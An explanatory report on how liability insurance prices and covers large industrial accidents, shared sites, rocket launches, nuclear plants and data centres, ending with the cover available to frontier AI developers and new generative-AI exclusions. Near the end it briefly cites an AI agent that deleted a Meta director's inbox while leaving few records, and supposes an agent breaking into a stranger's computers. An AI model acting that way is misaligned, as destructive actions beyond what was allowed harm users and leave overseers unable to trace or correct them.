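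A cheap plant can create a very large liability. West Fertilizer, a small company in Texas, insured all its buildings and equipment for about $4.45 million. When its ammonium nitrate exploded in 2013, total losses were more than 50 times that amount.

AXA XL's guide to estimating losses at oil and chemical sites is intended only for property loss prevention, and the insurer warns against using it to specify protection for people. Methods for estimating liability are less mature. *Reinsurance and Catastrophe Modeling* (Ramarui, 2026), a presentation about wildfires by the broker Marsh, describes them as "still developing" and lists injuries, evacuation, contamination and legal fees among the possible costs.

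### Cover and cost in three accidents

#### West Fertilizer, 2013

The explosion killed 15 people, injured more than 260 and damaged about 150 buildings outside the site. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board's investigation report, *West Fertilizer Company Fire and Explosion* (2016), puts total losses at nearly $250 million, including about $230 million of insurance-related losses. West Fertilizer had $1 million of liability cover, or 0.4% of the total. Victims' own insurers probably paid most of the insured losses.

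Many residents had no home or rental insurance and relied on charities and federal aid. The aid exceeded $16 million in the first six months, but over $9 million of it was loans. The company filed for bankruptcy, so victims had little prospect of recovering their remaining losses from it. In Business Insurance (2016), an official of the Insurance Council of Texas attributed the company's "pretty minimal" cover to its quiet record.

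Texas required $1.5 million of liability cover for amusement rides and $300,000 for tow trucks, but none for facilities that stored ammonium nitrate. Even $1.5 million of cover would have paid for less than 1% of the losses from the explosion in West, Texas.

#### Buncefield, 2005

Total and Chevron, which owned 60% and 40% of the joint venture whose tank overflowed, agreed to pay claims in those proportions while they argued over who was ultimately responsible. The claims reportedly exceeded £750 million. The High Court held Total wholly liable in 2009, and an appeal failed the next year, according to Process Engineering's *Total loses out twice in Buncefield High Court appeal* (2010).

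Total could expect to recover little from its suppliers. The company that had installed and maintained the tank's gauge went into liquidation before the trial. The maker of the switch, TAV Engineering, relied on terms that limited its liability to 5% of the contract price (Casemine's *West London Pipeline and Storage Ltd & Anor v. Total UK Ltd*). Total asked the court to make TAV disclose its insurance, but the court ruled that it had no power to do so (Pinsent Masons' *West London Pipeline & Storage Limited v Total UK Limited*). TAV later settled with Total. The courts decided who owed the money but did not decide how much of it Total's own insurers would pay.

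Some claimants waited years. The Independent reported that the joint venture had settled almost 70% of 3,545 claims by the 2009 ruling, leaving more than 1,000 open. An official inquiry put the total cost at about £1 billion, including losses to aviation (Conrad, 2008), though some of that cost probably never became a claim against Total.

#### Deepwater Horizon, 2010

BP was developing an oil field in the Gulf of Mexico with a drilling rig owned by Transocean. After the rig sank and more than 200 million gallons of oil escaped, BP sought cover under Transocean's policies. The insurers accepted that BP was an additional insured, meaning Transocean's policies also covered BP to some extent. But the drilling contract made Transocean liable for losses above the surface and BP for those below it.

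In February 2015, the Texas Supreme Court ruled eight to one that this contract also limited BP's insurance, according to Beveridge & Diamond's *Texas Supreme Court Rules Additional-Insured Coverage is Limited by Underlying Indemnification Agreement* (2015). The ruling blocked BP's access to $750 million of cover for a spill that had already cost it more than $28 billion, Carrier Management (2015) reported. An underwriter pricing cover for a drilling contractor therefore has to read the contractor's agreements with oil companies, which can determine whose losses the policy covers.

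The $750 million would have paid for less than 3% of BP's costs. BP had to bear most of the loss because no insurance market could have covered it. Some years later, the broker Willis Towers Watson put the theoretical maximum for energy liability cover at about $3 billion, according to Insurance Insider's *'Continued gloom' for energy liability insureds as hard market persists*.

### Prices and capacity after large losses

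Insurers call a market hard when cover is scarce and expensive, and soft when it is plentiful and cheap. The $3 billion figure dates from a hard market, when cover above a certain amount was "effectively unavailable at any price". In practice, energy companies could buy only about $800 million of cover, according to Insurance Insider's *Energy liability contraction leaves just $800mn of 'real' capacity available*.

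In April 2026 prices were still falling for both property and liability cover, even though accidents at refineries and other processing plants had cost $6.8 billion in 2025 (Bolivar, 2026, in *Falling rates persist in energy insurance despite rising loss activity*). Rupert Mackenzie of the broker Willis, quoted by Reinsurance News, said the losses were too small to offset the surplus of capital. A large loss therefore raises prices only if it removes enough capital or frightens enough insurers, as the attacks of September 2001 did. When a company bears most of its own loss, as BP did, less capital leaves the insurance market.

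Liability cover became easier to buy in some markets but not in others. Insurance Business' *2026 energy insurance softening signals a buyer-friendly shift* describes a softer international liability market, with ample cover and good results for insurers. ProgramBusiness' *State of the Market Report* describes tighter conditions, with underwriters holding firm on limits and retentions amid very large jury awards. The tighter conditions probably reflect the United States, where such awards are a particular concern. CIR Magazine's *Energy market pricing disconnected from risk trends* reports that liability insurance remained broadly profitable, although insurers worried about litigation and whether they had reserved enough for old claims.

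Insurance Business reports price cuts across energy insurance of 10% to 15% at ordinary renewals and 20% to 50% in competitive tenders. In the refinery example, a 20% cut would lower the premium by about $1 million, which is as much as the insurers expect to pay in claims.

### Did inspections and prices improve safety?

Safety improvements can save a buyer much less than a change in the insurance market. If the example refinery halved its chance of an explosion, expected claims above $10 million would fall by about $89,000 a year. If insurers held the same amount of capital, the premium would fall by about $110,000, or 2%. That saving might pay for extra inspections but hardly for rebuilding a process unit.

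Energy companies without past losses also get better terms, while those with losses face more cautious underwriting, according to Insurance Business. This gives companies a reason to prevent frequent small accidents. But a dangerous plant can have a clean record for decades, so insurers mostly adjust terms for rare large accidents after they happen.

Inspections led to some repairs at West Fertilizer. Triangle, its insurer until the end of 2009, surveyed the site every year from 2006 and found corroded wiring, missing machine guards and no structured safety programme. After the 2007 survey, West Fertilizer reported dealing with three of ten recommendations. A year later it reported that it had settled or was working on seven of fourteen. Triangle then declined to renew the policy because of West Fertilizer's losses and its failure to follow advice.

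After the refusal, West Fertilizer bought the same $1 million of liability cover from U.S. Fire, and the Chemical Safety Board received no evidence that the new insurer inspected the site. U.S. Fire's lawyer said that a $1 million policy did not justify much activity on site. An insurer's threat to withdraw is weak if the customer can switch to a less demanding insurer. US nuclear operators cannot switch, because only one pool sells the liability cover they must carry.

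Triangle's inspectors had also missed the hazard that destroyed the plant. They recorded the ammonium nitrate as a security concern but did not examine the risk of fire or explosion. Triangle added federal rules on fertiliser storage to its inspection manual in November 2013, seven months after the accident.

Safety standards at British fuel depots also improved after the Buncefield explosion, but the main pressure came from outside the insurance industry. The Environment Agency's *Buncefield 20 years since the incident that changed how we regulate* (2025) describes new standards that regulators wrote with trade associations and professional bodies. Five companies paid £9.5 million in fines and costs, a British record for a single incident at the time. The claims against Total were almost 80 times as large, so liability gave companies a much stronger financial reason than the fines did to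 prevent another explosion.

These cases cannot show how many accidents inspections prevented, because a prevented accident results in no claim. The Chemical Safety Board nevertheless argued that insurers would inspect more thoroughly if they had more money at stake. A 2015 bill requiring Texas ammonium nitrate sites to carry liability insurance did not pass.

The U.S. Chemical Safety Board also asked the Texas Department of Insurance to advise insurers on how to inspect such sites. The department replied that state inspectors had found the sites in compliance with a 2015 storage law, and that it would issue no guidance beyond what Texas law required. The Board closed the recommendation in July 2021 and classed the response as unacceptable, according to its *Recommendation Status Change Summary* (2021).

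## Adjusting the price for neighbours and shared sites

A plant's liability premium depends partly on what its neighbours own. If a company builds a $2 billion factory beside a chemical plant, an explosion at the plant could lead to much larger claims, although the plant is no more dangerous than before. Sharing a site can also make accidents more likely to spread, and it affects how much cover insurers will sell there. Underwriters need to estimate these effects separately because they do not all change the price in the same direction.

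| Effect | Premium | Cover on offer |
|---|---|---|
| More valuable property within reach | Rises | Unchanged, but may no longer be enough |
| Accidents that spread | Rises | Unchanged, but may no longer be enough |
| Several operators share one limit | Rises for the site, falls for each operator | Less for each operator |
| One insurer holds several policies on the site | May rise if cover becomes scarce | Falls |

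### One plant with and without a neighbour

Suppose a chemical plant has a 1-in-1,000 chance of exploding each year and buys liability cover with a limit of $500 million. The plant stands in open country, where an explosion would cause $50 million of claims. Another company then builds a $2 billion factory next door. The blast would destroy a tenth of the factory, and in one explosion out of five, fire would destroy the rest.

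The figures in the table are illustrative. They assume that expenses are 20% of the premium and that the return on capital is 1% of the largest payment the insurer might have to make.

| Situation | Largest payment | Expected claims per year | Premium |
|---|---|---|---|
| Isolated plant | $50m | $50,000 | $0.69m |
| Neighbour, blast damage only | $250m | $250,000 | $3.44m |
| Neighbour, fire can also spread | $500m | $300,000 | $6.63m |
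| Two such plants sharing one limit | $500m | $600,000 | $7.00m |

The neighbour raises expected claims sixfold but the premium almost tenfold. Most of the last increase in the premium comes from the capital the insurer must hold, because the possibility of a spreading fire adds only $50,000 a year to expected claims but doubles the largest payment the insurer could have to make. A fire that destroyed the factory would cause $2.05 billion of claims, so the plant's owner would still owe $1.55 billion after the insurance ran out.

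Once claims can reach the policy limit, a more valuable neighbour adds little to the premium. If the factory were worth $20 billion, every explosion would use up the $500 million limit, but the premium would rise only to $6.88 million. The plant's owner or the victims would bear the loss above the limit.

The last row shows two equally dangerous plants, each worth $2 billion, whose owners buy one policy together. Each owner pays $3.5 million instead of $6.63 million, but they have $500 million of cover between them instead of $1 billion, and one accident could use up all of it.

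Insurers also watch their accumulation, the total they could owe across all their policies from one event. An insurer willing to risk $100 million on one explosion can sell an isolated plant $100 million of cover. If the plant is next door to a factory that already has $60 million of property insurance from the same insurer, the insurer can offer the plant only $40 million. The broker must then find more insurers to provide the same total cover, and the last ones to join may charge more.

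### Federal property beside the launch pad

US launch companies often work on federal land, close to NASA or military buildings and pads. The eCFR's *Financial Responsibility for Licensed and Permitted Activities*, the current text of the launch insurance rules, requires separate cover for this property. The cover must include everything at a federal launch site that the government, or its contractors involved in the launch, own, lease, occupy or look after.

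The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) bases the required amount of cover on a maximum probable loss (MPL), as it does for third parties, but uses a less extreme accident, with a threshold of 1 in 100,000 per launch instead of 1 in 10 million. The company never needs more than $100 million of this cover, or more than the market offers at a reasonable cost.

Suppose a rocket has a 1-in-5,000 chance of exploding on its pad and damaging $60 million of federal property. It also has a 1-in-200,000 chance of destroying a $400 million assembly building. The larger loss is too rare to count, so the company needs $60 million of cover. If the building stood closer to the pad and the chance of losing it were 1 in 50,000, the MPL would be $400 million. The company would need only $100 million of cover, and the government would bear the other $300 million unless the company's wilful misconduct caused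 the loss.

Because of the $100 million cap, a more valuable federal neighbour can raise the launch company's premium only up to a point. In its 2017 report to Congress, the FAA quotes a 1988 Senate report that described these launch facilities as critical to national security and called for them to be protected "as fully as possible". The cap leaves taxpayers to provide much of that protection.

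The requirement covers federal property but not state or municipal property, even on federal land. In October 2014 an Orbital Sciences rocket failed during lift-off at NASA's Wallops Flight Facility in Virginia and did about $15 million of damage to a launch pad owned by a state authority. GAO reports that Orbital and the authority each paid $5 million towards repairs. NASA added $5 million to an existing contract with the authority, using money intended for other space projects. Its inspector general later confirmed that NASA was not financially responsible for the damage, and found that the insurance policy in force covered aviation operations but excluded spacecraft and launch vehicles.

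In 2016, all three spaceport operators with recent commercial launches told GAO they had property and liability cover. But several operators did not know whether a launch company's policy would pay for damage to their property or whether they had to insure it themselves. Most operators wanted a rule requiring launch companies to buy the cover, while most launch companies preferred to keep negotiating it launch by launch.

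### Cross-waivers and rivals on the next pad

The launch company, its customers and the contractors of both must sign cross-waivers for a US launch. Each agrees to pay for damage to its own property and injuries to its own employees, whoever was at fault, and gives up claims against the others. The US government also signs if it or its contractors are involved, but it can still claim on the insurance that the launch company must buy for federal property.

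Suppose a rocket explodes with a customer's $300 million satellite on board. Under the waiver, the customer cannot claim against the launch company for the satellite, so the company's liability insurer does not have to price that loss. This lowers the launch company's liability premium, but the customer needs its own property insurance, and that premium includes the risk. The waiver does not apply to wilful misconduct, and a company that fails to pass it on to its contractors may have to pay those contractors' claims itself.

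A rival company using the next pad is a third party unless it takes part in the launch. It can claim for damage to its hangar or rocket, and the launch company's liability premium should account for those potential losses.

A neighbour can be a third party at one launch and a participant at another, because the rules count makers of rocket components as contractors. Blue Origin makes the main engines for the Vulcan rocket of its competitor United Launch Alliance. It would probably have to bear the loss if a Vulcan damaged its pad at Cape Canaveral, but it could claim against SpaceX if SpaceX's Starship damaged the same pad.

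#### Losses that the MPL may leave out

The MPL may exclude some valuable property on the next pad. The FAA's rulemaking committee asked the agency to confirm that "transient property", which is at the site only temporarily, such as rockets and payloads, does not contribute to MPLs. If the FAA agrees, damage to a rival's rocket could lead to a large third-party claim, but the rocket's presence would not raise the cover that the FAA requires.

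The rules require insurance for all federal property at the site, with no exception for transient property such as government satellites and rockets. A company may therefore have to insure a government satellite that the FAA left out when it set the amount of cover. The committee wants to remove transient property from the government policy as well, so the government would bear those losses.

Neighbouring workers who stay at their posts for essential tasks also count for less in the maximum probable loss (MPL), because the FAA includes their injuries only if the probability is at least 1 in 100,000 per launch. An underwriter still has to allow for claims from rarer accidents.

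The required insurance probably doesn't cover lost time. The rules define liability as an obligation to pay for bodily injury or property damage, and property damage as harm to tangible property. If a failed launch closed the range for a month, a rival with an undamaged rocket could lose a month of business and have no claim that the required policy must pay. The rival could seek business interruption insurance, but many of those policies pay only after physical damage.

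### Starship's neighbours in Florida

One launch company's hazards can extend to its neighbours on a shared site. In 2024 SpaceX was planning up to 44 Starship launches a year from Launch Complex 39A at NASA's Kennedy Space Center, and Blue Origin asked the FAA to cap the number of launches and landings. According to Space.com's *SpaceX rivals challenge Starship launch license in Florida over environmental, safety concerns*, Blue Origin warned that the rocket would hold an "unprecedented" 5,200 metric tons of fuel and argued that the safety zones would overlap the pads, hangars and offices of several companies besides SpaceX, including its own.

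United Launch Alliance sent the FAA a longer and harsher objection. Flying's *Blue Origin Urges FAA to Cap SpaceX Launches at Kennedy* reports that Blue Origin counted 449 employees at Cape Canaveral directly affected by local launches. The FAA still named licensing Starship at the site as its preferred option in its final environmental review.

These objections suggest two ways premiums could rise. SpaceX's liability insurers could face larger claims because an explosion could damage more valuable property. The neighbours' property insurers could face more frequent damage, although they could try to recover their payouts from SpaceX. The objections are evidence that the neighbours expect disruption and fear damage, but not of what insurers charge for it. These premiums are rarely public, so outsiders cannot easily check whether either has risen.

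The FAA calculates the MPL for a single launch, so it also doesn't reflect how frequent launches increase a neighbour's risk. Suppose each launch has a 1-in-10,000 chance of wrecking the hangar next door. At 44 launches a year, the hangar's owner faces a yearly chance of about 1 in 230. SpaceX has proposed as many as 456 launches and 912 landings a year at its Texas site (Grush, 2026, *SpaceX Plan to Launch 456 Starships a Year in Texas Under Review*). At 456 launches, the yearly chance would be about 1 in 22, before counting the landings. The insurance limit SpaceX needs would not change, but an underwriter selling a yearly policy would need to collect about ten times as much for expected claims.

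A company can reduce the risk to neighbours by buying enough land to keep them far from its hazardous operations. *SpaceX Plans $100 Billion Louisiana Site in Post-IPO Growth Push* (Grush and Hull, 2026) describes a planned Starship site of about 125,000 acres on the Louisiana coast. If the pads are well inside the boundary, an explosion on the ground would do little damage to other people's property. SpaceX would still need liability cover for people under the flight path. Insuring its own property would be a larger problem, because an insurer that covered several pads and factories there could lose on all of them in one hurricane.

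### Reactors that share one limit

US nuclear plants already share limits, as the two chemical plants do in the example. A second reactor adds to the risk on a site but not to the $500 million that insurers can pay. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission says the premium for a second or third reactor is lower for this reason. The average premium for all sites in 2025 was about $1.5 million, compared with $1.1 million for a site with one reactor.

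The discount can be roughly estimated by combining those figures with the average number of reactors per site. The United States has 94 operating reactors at 54 sites, or about 1.74 per site. If the extra 0.74 of a reactor accounts for the extra $400,000, each additional reactor costs about $540,000 to insure, roughly half as much as the first. The estimate is rough because the averages are rounded and sites with several reactors may differ in other ways.

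The capital that insurers hold could explain a discount of about that size. The next table adds a second reactor, with an equal and independent risk, to one of the earlier breakdowns of a $1.1 million premium. It assumes that insurers hold $5 million of capital for one reactor or two, because the limit is the same.

| | One reactor | Two reactors |
|---|---|---|
| Expected claims | $0.38m | $0.76m |
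| 10% return on $5m of capital | $0.50m | $0.50m |
| Expenses, 20% of the premium | $0.22m | $0.32m |
| Premium for the site | $1.10m | $1.58m |
| Premium per reactor | $1.10m | $0.79m |

The second reactor adds $480,000, or 43% of the price of the first. Sharing the limit barely reduces expected claims, because two separate large accidents at the same site are very unlikely. An insurer that raised its capital in line with the chance of a loss would therefore offer a smaller discount.

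#### Accidents at several reactors

The example assumes that accidents at the two reactors are unrelated, but one event can damage several reactors, and an accident at one can spread to another. Both happened within days at Fukushima Daiichi in Japan in March 2011. A tsunami knocked out power to several reactors at once, and the fuel melted in three of the six. Hydrogen from unit 3 then flowed through connected ventilation pipes into unit 4's building and exploded, although there was no fuel in unit 4's reactor.

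For an insurer, linked accidents can justify a larger discount. If one flood would destroy both reactors, and either accident alone would use up the $500 million limit, the second reactor adds nothing to the insurer's expected claims. But in a smaller accident, like the one at Three Mile Island, damage to a second reactor can still increase the payment.

Victims have the opposite interest, because a flood that damages two reactors may cause far more harm than one that damages a single reactor, while the cover stays at $500 million. Japanese law required ¥120 billion of financial security for the whole Fukushima site, and compensation has since exceeded ¥10 trillion, more than 80 times as much. The private insurers' policy excluded earthquakes and tsunamis, so the government paid the ¥120 billion under a separate agreement.

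#### Preventing one accident from using several policies

The early US nuclear pools also worried about owing money on several policies after one accident. McClure describes a clause that capped their total payment when radioactive material escaped from two or more facilities, such as independent reactors that polluted the same river. By 1968 each site could have a $74 million policy, but the pools would pay no more than $74 million for the whole event. If two sites each faced $60 million of claims, the cover would fall $46 million short, even though neither site's claims exceeded its own policy limit.

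The pools also tried to stop their property and liability policies from paying twice for the same loss. A plant's nuclear property policy excluded contamination that came from outside its premises, since another facility's liability policy might cover it. The property insurers gave up the right to sue suppliers for nuclear damage, because the liability pools might have insured the same suppliers. Otherwise, an insurer in both pools would have paid legal fees to move a loss from one of its policies to another.

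When a utility built a second reactor beside its first, the government treated the new one as off-site property until its fuel arrived, so if the first reactor contaminated the half-built one, the utility could claim under its own liability policy. The liability pools were therefore providing a kind of property insurance for an expensive neighbouring reactor. They disliked doing so, but their policies had to match the government's protection.

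### Industrial parks and domino accidents

In a chemical park, a fire at one company can burst a neighbour's tank and cause a second, larger accident. Engineers call this a domino accident. The European Union's Seveso III Directive requires authorities to identify groups of hazardous sites that are so close together that a major accident is more likely or would be more serious. The companies in each group must exchange information about their hazards.

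An engineer estimates the risk of a domino accident in five steps:

1. List the fires and explosions that could happen at the first site, with their probabilities.
2. Calculate the heat and blast pressure that would reach each of the neighbour's tanks and pipes.
3. Compare these with the levels that could damage the equipment. A common screening value for an ordinary storage tank is 15 kilowatts of heat per square metre, if the fire lasts long enough.
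4. Estimate the chance that each tank fails, allowing for water sprays, insulation and the time firefighters need to arrive.
5. Model the second accident, and add its harm and probability to the exceedance curve.

Far enough from a fire, the heat falls roughly with the square of the distance. If a tank 50 metres away receives 40 kilowatts per square metre, one at 100 metres receives about 10. The 15-kilowatt level lies at about 82 metres, so moving the tank from 50 to 100 metres would probably prevent this fire from spreading by heat alone. Flying debris and drifting gas can travel much further.

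Neighbours can also increase how often a company causes harm. Suppose a gas tank has a 1-in-10,000 yearly chance of rupturing because of its owner's mistakes. A plant next door has a serious fire once in 1,000 years on average, and one fire in ten would burst the tank, so the neighbour doubles the chance of a rupture. Whether that also doubles the tank owner's expected liability depends on the law. Under strict liability, the owner might have to pay even if the neighbour's fire caused the rupture. If liability requires negligence, the owner could argue that it had taken due care and that the neighbour was to blame.

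The explosion at the Buncefield fuel depot shows how one operator can become liable for damage across a whole shared site. Fuel overflowed from one tank, and the explosion that followed started fires in more than 20 large tanks at a depot used by several oil companies. The liability insurer of the company responsible for the overflow had to consider the other companies' tanks and fuel, as well as the businesses outside the fence. An underwriter who looked only at the first tank would have underestimated the claims from the depot's other users.

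Companies that share a site often use contracts to decide who will pay for accidents. One common contract makes each company responsible for injuries to its own workers, even if another company caused them. In 1988 an explosion and fire on the Piper Alpha oil platform in the North Sea killed 167 people, and the operator's insurers compensated the families. Most of the dead had worked for contractors, which had agreed to indemnify the operator for such claims. In 2002 the House of Lords ruled that the contractors had to honour those agreements, even though the operator's insurers had already paid.

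When a contractor indemnifies an operator, the contractor's liability premium can depend on an accident that it neither caused nor could have prevented. The indemnity lowers the operator's expected cost only if the contractor can pay. If a small contractor promises to cover $200 million of claims but has $10 million of insurance, most of the risk stays with the operator. Insurers that cover both companies gain little from the transfer, because they may pay under either policy.

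### Data-centre campuses

Data-centre campuses concentrate very large property values on one site. In October 2025 Meta put the development cost of its Hyperion campus in Louisiana at about $27 billion for the buildings and their power, cooling and network infrastructure, excluding servers. That year the broker Marsh launched a facility with €1 billion of cover for data-centre construction, about 4% of Hyperion's cost. The market has been growing quickly, so these figures may be out of date.

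The owner may not need property cover for the whole value, because one fire is unlikely to destroy every building. If the $27 billion were divided equally among ten well-separated buildings, losing one would cost $2.7 billion plus the cost of its servers. Space between the buildings can stop a fire from spreading, but a tornado or hailstorm could damage several at once. If the buildings share an electricity substation, its failure could interrupt work in all of them without damaging any.

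Several insured companies may also have property in the same hall. Suppose an insurer covers $40 million of the landlord's buildings, $40 million of a tenant's servers and $30 million of a lender's interest in other equipment. A single fire could cost it $110 million, although no policy exceeds $40 million. An insurer that records only the policyholders' head-office addresses would miss this accumulation.

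Liability for physical harm to outsiders is separate from the owner's risk of property loss and usually much smaller. A data centre's batteries can catch fire, its diesel tanks can leak, and smoke can force people nearby to leave their homes. But the cost of replacing $27 billion of buildings is a property loss for the owner and does not create equally large claims by the public.

The campus's value matters much more to the liability insurers of its neighbours and contractors, because a gas-fired power station beside the campus, or an electrician working inside it, could cause billions of dollars of damage to property there. Few liability programmes cover that much, so construction contracts often prevent the owner's property insurer from suing contractors over damage it has paid for. The property premium then has to cover the contractors' mistakes, as with the cross-waivers for rocket launches.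 Claims from many customers who rely on one AI model accumulate differently, because they do not depend on where the servers are.

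## What liability cover AI developers can buy

In late 2026, frontier AI developers (the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models) could buy ordinary business insurance and a few specialist AI policies, but not billions of dollars of liability cover. The best-known figure for any developer's cover is $300 million, for OpenAI, and it may be too high. Dozens of US insurers have filed forms that let them exclude AI from ordinary policies.

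### What developers hold

Brokers say the big AI companies have the usual corporate policies, according to *AI runs into its next big obstacle*, a Wall Street Journal article carried by Hindustan Times. The table shows the policies that matter most for liability, with invented examples.

| Policy | What it mainly covers | Example |
|---|---|---|
| General liability | Injury, damage to physical property, and some harms such as defamation | A chatbot's wiring instructions cause a fire |
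| Cyber | Data breaches and security failures | Hackers steal users' conversations |
| Errors and omissions | Customers' losses from faulty services | A model corrupts a client's accounts |
| Directors and officers | Claims over how leaders ran the company | Shareholders sue over a concealed safety problem |

Some AI accidents fit none of these well. Suppose an AI agent, a system that carries out tasks without constant supervision, breaks into a stranger's computers. The victim isn't a customer, the damage isn't physical and nobody has attacked the developer's own systems. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (Leung, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) points out that the same AI loss can look like a cyber incident, a technology error or a professional failure, and each description leads to a different policy.

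Errors-and-omissions and directors' policies are usually claims-made, so a claim falls under the policy in force when it is made. In Help Net Security's *When AI quietly breaks things, who pays?* (2026), the insurance lawyer David Halbreich explains how a merger can leave a gap in cover. Suppose a developer buys a smaller AI company, and a customer later sues over a fault that the smaller company introduced before the merger and the combined company failed to fix. The old insurer may refuse to pay because some of the conduct came after the merger, and the new insurer may refuse because some came before it.

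#### OpenAI's $300 million

The $300 million figure comes from an October 2025 Financial Times report, which Reuters summarised but could not verify (Dey, 2025). According to the report, OpenAI had obtained cover of up to that amount for "emerging AI risks" through the broker Aon. One person told the newspaper that the true figure was significantly lower. Everyone the newspaper spoke to agreed that the cover fell far short of the possible cost of OpenAI's lawsuits.

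*The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026), from the Washington think tank CSIS, also puts OpenAI's cover at roughly $300 million, but only as a reported figure. "Emerging AI risks" could mean several things, so the figure doesn't show how much cover OpenAI has for deaths or physical damage.

#### Anthropic's registration statement

In October 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published the registration statement that US companies must file before selling shares to the public. In passages quoted in a National Law Review article, the company warns that every individual insurer, and "potentially the insurance industry in the aggregate", may lack the capacity or expertise to cover a catastrophic AI incident. It calls the market for AI-specific insurance "nascent and evolving" and says it may be unable to get some kinds of cover on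 reasonable terms, or at all. The quoted passages contain no limits, premiums or names of insurers.

Companies list risks in IPO filings partly to protect themselves from later lawsuits, and risks take up 93 of the 335 pages in Anthropic's filing (CBS News, *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*). But people who arrange and sell insurance also think there is too little cover for AI developers. Kevin Kalinich, head of cyber risk at Aon, told the Financial Times that the industry lacks "enough capacity for (model) providers". George Lewin-Smith, who runs the AI insurer Testudo, says the biggest developers would buy billions of dollars of cover if it existed.

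#### Self-insurance

Developers therefore keep most of the risk. At the end of June 2026, Anthropic had $112.4 billion in cash and $19.3 billion in short-term investments, according to Zvi's *Anthropic Files Its S-1*. The $1.5 billion it agreed to pay authors in a 2025 copyright settlement is about 1% of that total. But Zvi also puts Anthropic's commitments to buy computing power at roughly $800 billion, so Anthropic may have spent much of the money before a large claim arrives.

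OpenAI has considered setting up a captive, an insurer owned by the company it insures. The Decoder's *OpenAI and Anthropic could use investor funds* reports that OpenAI could draw on about $60 billion from investors for self-insurance. A captive would set some of this money aside for claims, but OpenAI would still bear any loss alone unless the captive bought reinsurance.

### Silent cover

Most insurance for AI is silent cover, meaning that the policy neither names AI nor excludes it. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), which certifies and insures AI agents, estimates that silent cover accounts for over 90% of insurers' exposure to AI. The estimate appears in *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (July 2026), which AIUC wrote with researchers from Anthropic, OpenAI and other organisations. Rosanes reports in *Insurers face hidden AI liability as agent risks multiply* that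 the exposure is concentrated in the four kinds of policy in the table above.

The 90% figure can only be rough, because insurers whose policies don't mention AI have little reason to record how much AI risk those policies carry. AIUC also sells the alternative to silent cover. PYMNTS's *Insurance Industry May Be Unprepared for Agentic AI Risks* (2026) reports that some people in the industry consider such warnings overblown and part of a campaign to sell new products.

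Silent cover can be valuable to the insured. If a policy covers all bodily injury apart from listed exclusions, and AI isn't one of them, the insurer needs some other reason to refuse a claim. But the insurer has probably charged nothing for the risk, as with terrorism cover before September 2001. Regulation Tomorrow's *Silent AI risks finally make some noise* (2026) adds that the risk is concentrated around a few model providers, so one faulty model could lead to claims under many policies at once.

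Insurers can also deny AI claims under older exclusions. Bloomberg Law's *What Anthropic's IPO Reveals About AI and Insurance Exposures* lists broad exclusions for cyber incidents, professional services and intellectual property among those that may apply. Another National Law Review article warns that an insurer might argue that an injury was no accident, because the company deployed the AI system on purpose.

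### What the new exclusions remove

Verisk's Insurance Services Office writes standard policy wording that most US commercial insurers use. In January 2026 it introduced optional exclusions for generative AI. The table is based on Verisk's descriptions of these exclusions in Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026).

| Form | Policy it changes | Harm from generative AI that it excludes |
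|---|---|---|
| CG 40 47 | General liability | Bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury |
| CG 40 48 | General liability | Personal and advertising injury only |
| CG 35 08 | Products and completed operations | Bodily injury and property damage |

Personal and advertising injury includes defamation and some copyright and privacy claims. Wolf River Electric, a solar company in Minnesota, is suing Google for at least $110 million because an AI-written search summary falsely stated that the state's attorney general had sued the company. Either CG 40 47 or CG 40 48 could exclude a claim like this. Of the two, only CG 40 47 would remove cover for a fire caused by a chatbot's bad advice.

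Verisk defines generative AI as a system trained on data "with the ability to create content or responses", according to Independent Agent's *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures*. Chatbots clearly meet this definition, but it is unclear whether "responses" would include the output of a system that only scores loan applications. Verisk is considering further optional exclusions for other AI exposures, including agents.

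The exclusions apply to harm "arising out of" generative AI. The National Law Review's article on exclusions explains that US insurers do not necessarily have to show that AI was the only cause. Such an exclusion may remove little cover from a builder that uses a chatbot to draft emails. But CG 40 47 would remove almost all of a frontier developer's cover for harm its products do to outsiders, though the policy would still pay for unrelated accidents, such as a visitor slipping on the office stairs.

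Some insurers have written broader exclusions of their own. WR Berkley's wording applies to "any actual or alleged use" of AI, including products that merely incorporate it, according to AI Central's *The coverage gap*. Berkley offers the exclusion for several specialist liability policies.

### How many insurers use the exclusions

By 31 July 2026, insurers had made 4,078 state filings of generative AI exclusions, of which 2,369 were in force. *The AI clause that may already be on your contractor client's policy* takes these figures from a review by Trades Coverage, an online insurance marketplace. The number of insurers is much smaller, because an insurer that files the same form in every state adds about 50 filings. CSIS counts more than 60 insurers that filed AI exclusions in 2026. It also cites an April report in The Information that state regulators had approved over 80% of requests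 for such exclusions.

A filing in force lets an insurer add the exclusion to its policies, but doesn't show that any policy contains it. AIG told the Illinois regulator that it had "no plans to implement" its exclusions, and a spokesman later said that the company adopts Verisk's standard forms automatically. Chubb can also use them.

Alana McMullin, a lawyer who defends clients in insurance disputes, told Insurance Journal that insurers will probably use the AI exclusions they have filed. CSIS thinks these exclusions could become normal in the next round of renewals. In November 2026, however, Bloomberg Law still described their rollout as limited and advised policyholders to worry more about older exclusions. None of this shows whether OpenAI's or Anthropic's policies exclude AI.

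### Insurers' reasons and Marsh's objection

Insurers have little claims history for generative AI. The cumulative number of US lawsuits over the technology grew by 978% between 2021 and 2025, though from a small base, according to Testudo figures cited by CSIS. AIG told its regulator that claims would probably increase over time.

Insurers also usually can't see which AI models a customer runs, what it uses them for or whether its safeguards exist, according to CSIS. The cause of an accident may be hard to establish too. The Casualty Actuarial Society's *The new liability surface of AI agents* describes an agent that deleted the inbox of a director at Meta's AI laboratory. It was hard to reconstruct what had happened because the agent had left few records and such systems can behave differently each time.

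The third reason is accumulation. Kalinich said that the industry could handle a single $400 million loss but not 1,000 or 10,000 linked claims from one AI provider's mistake, according to The Decoder's *Major insurers seek to exclude AI-related risks from corporate policies*. Suppose an insurer sells 5,000 businesses policies with a $2 million limit each, and a fault in one model leads a fifth of them to claim the full amount. The insurer would owe $2 billion, even if it never insured the model's developer.

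Accumulation is a better reason to exclude AI from the policies of businesses that use it than from a developer's own policy. An insurer with a $25 million share of a developer's cover can lose no more than $25 million on that policy, however many people the model harms. But if it also insures the developer's customers, a single fault in the model could lead to claims on many policies at once, and the insurer could lose far more.

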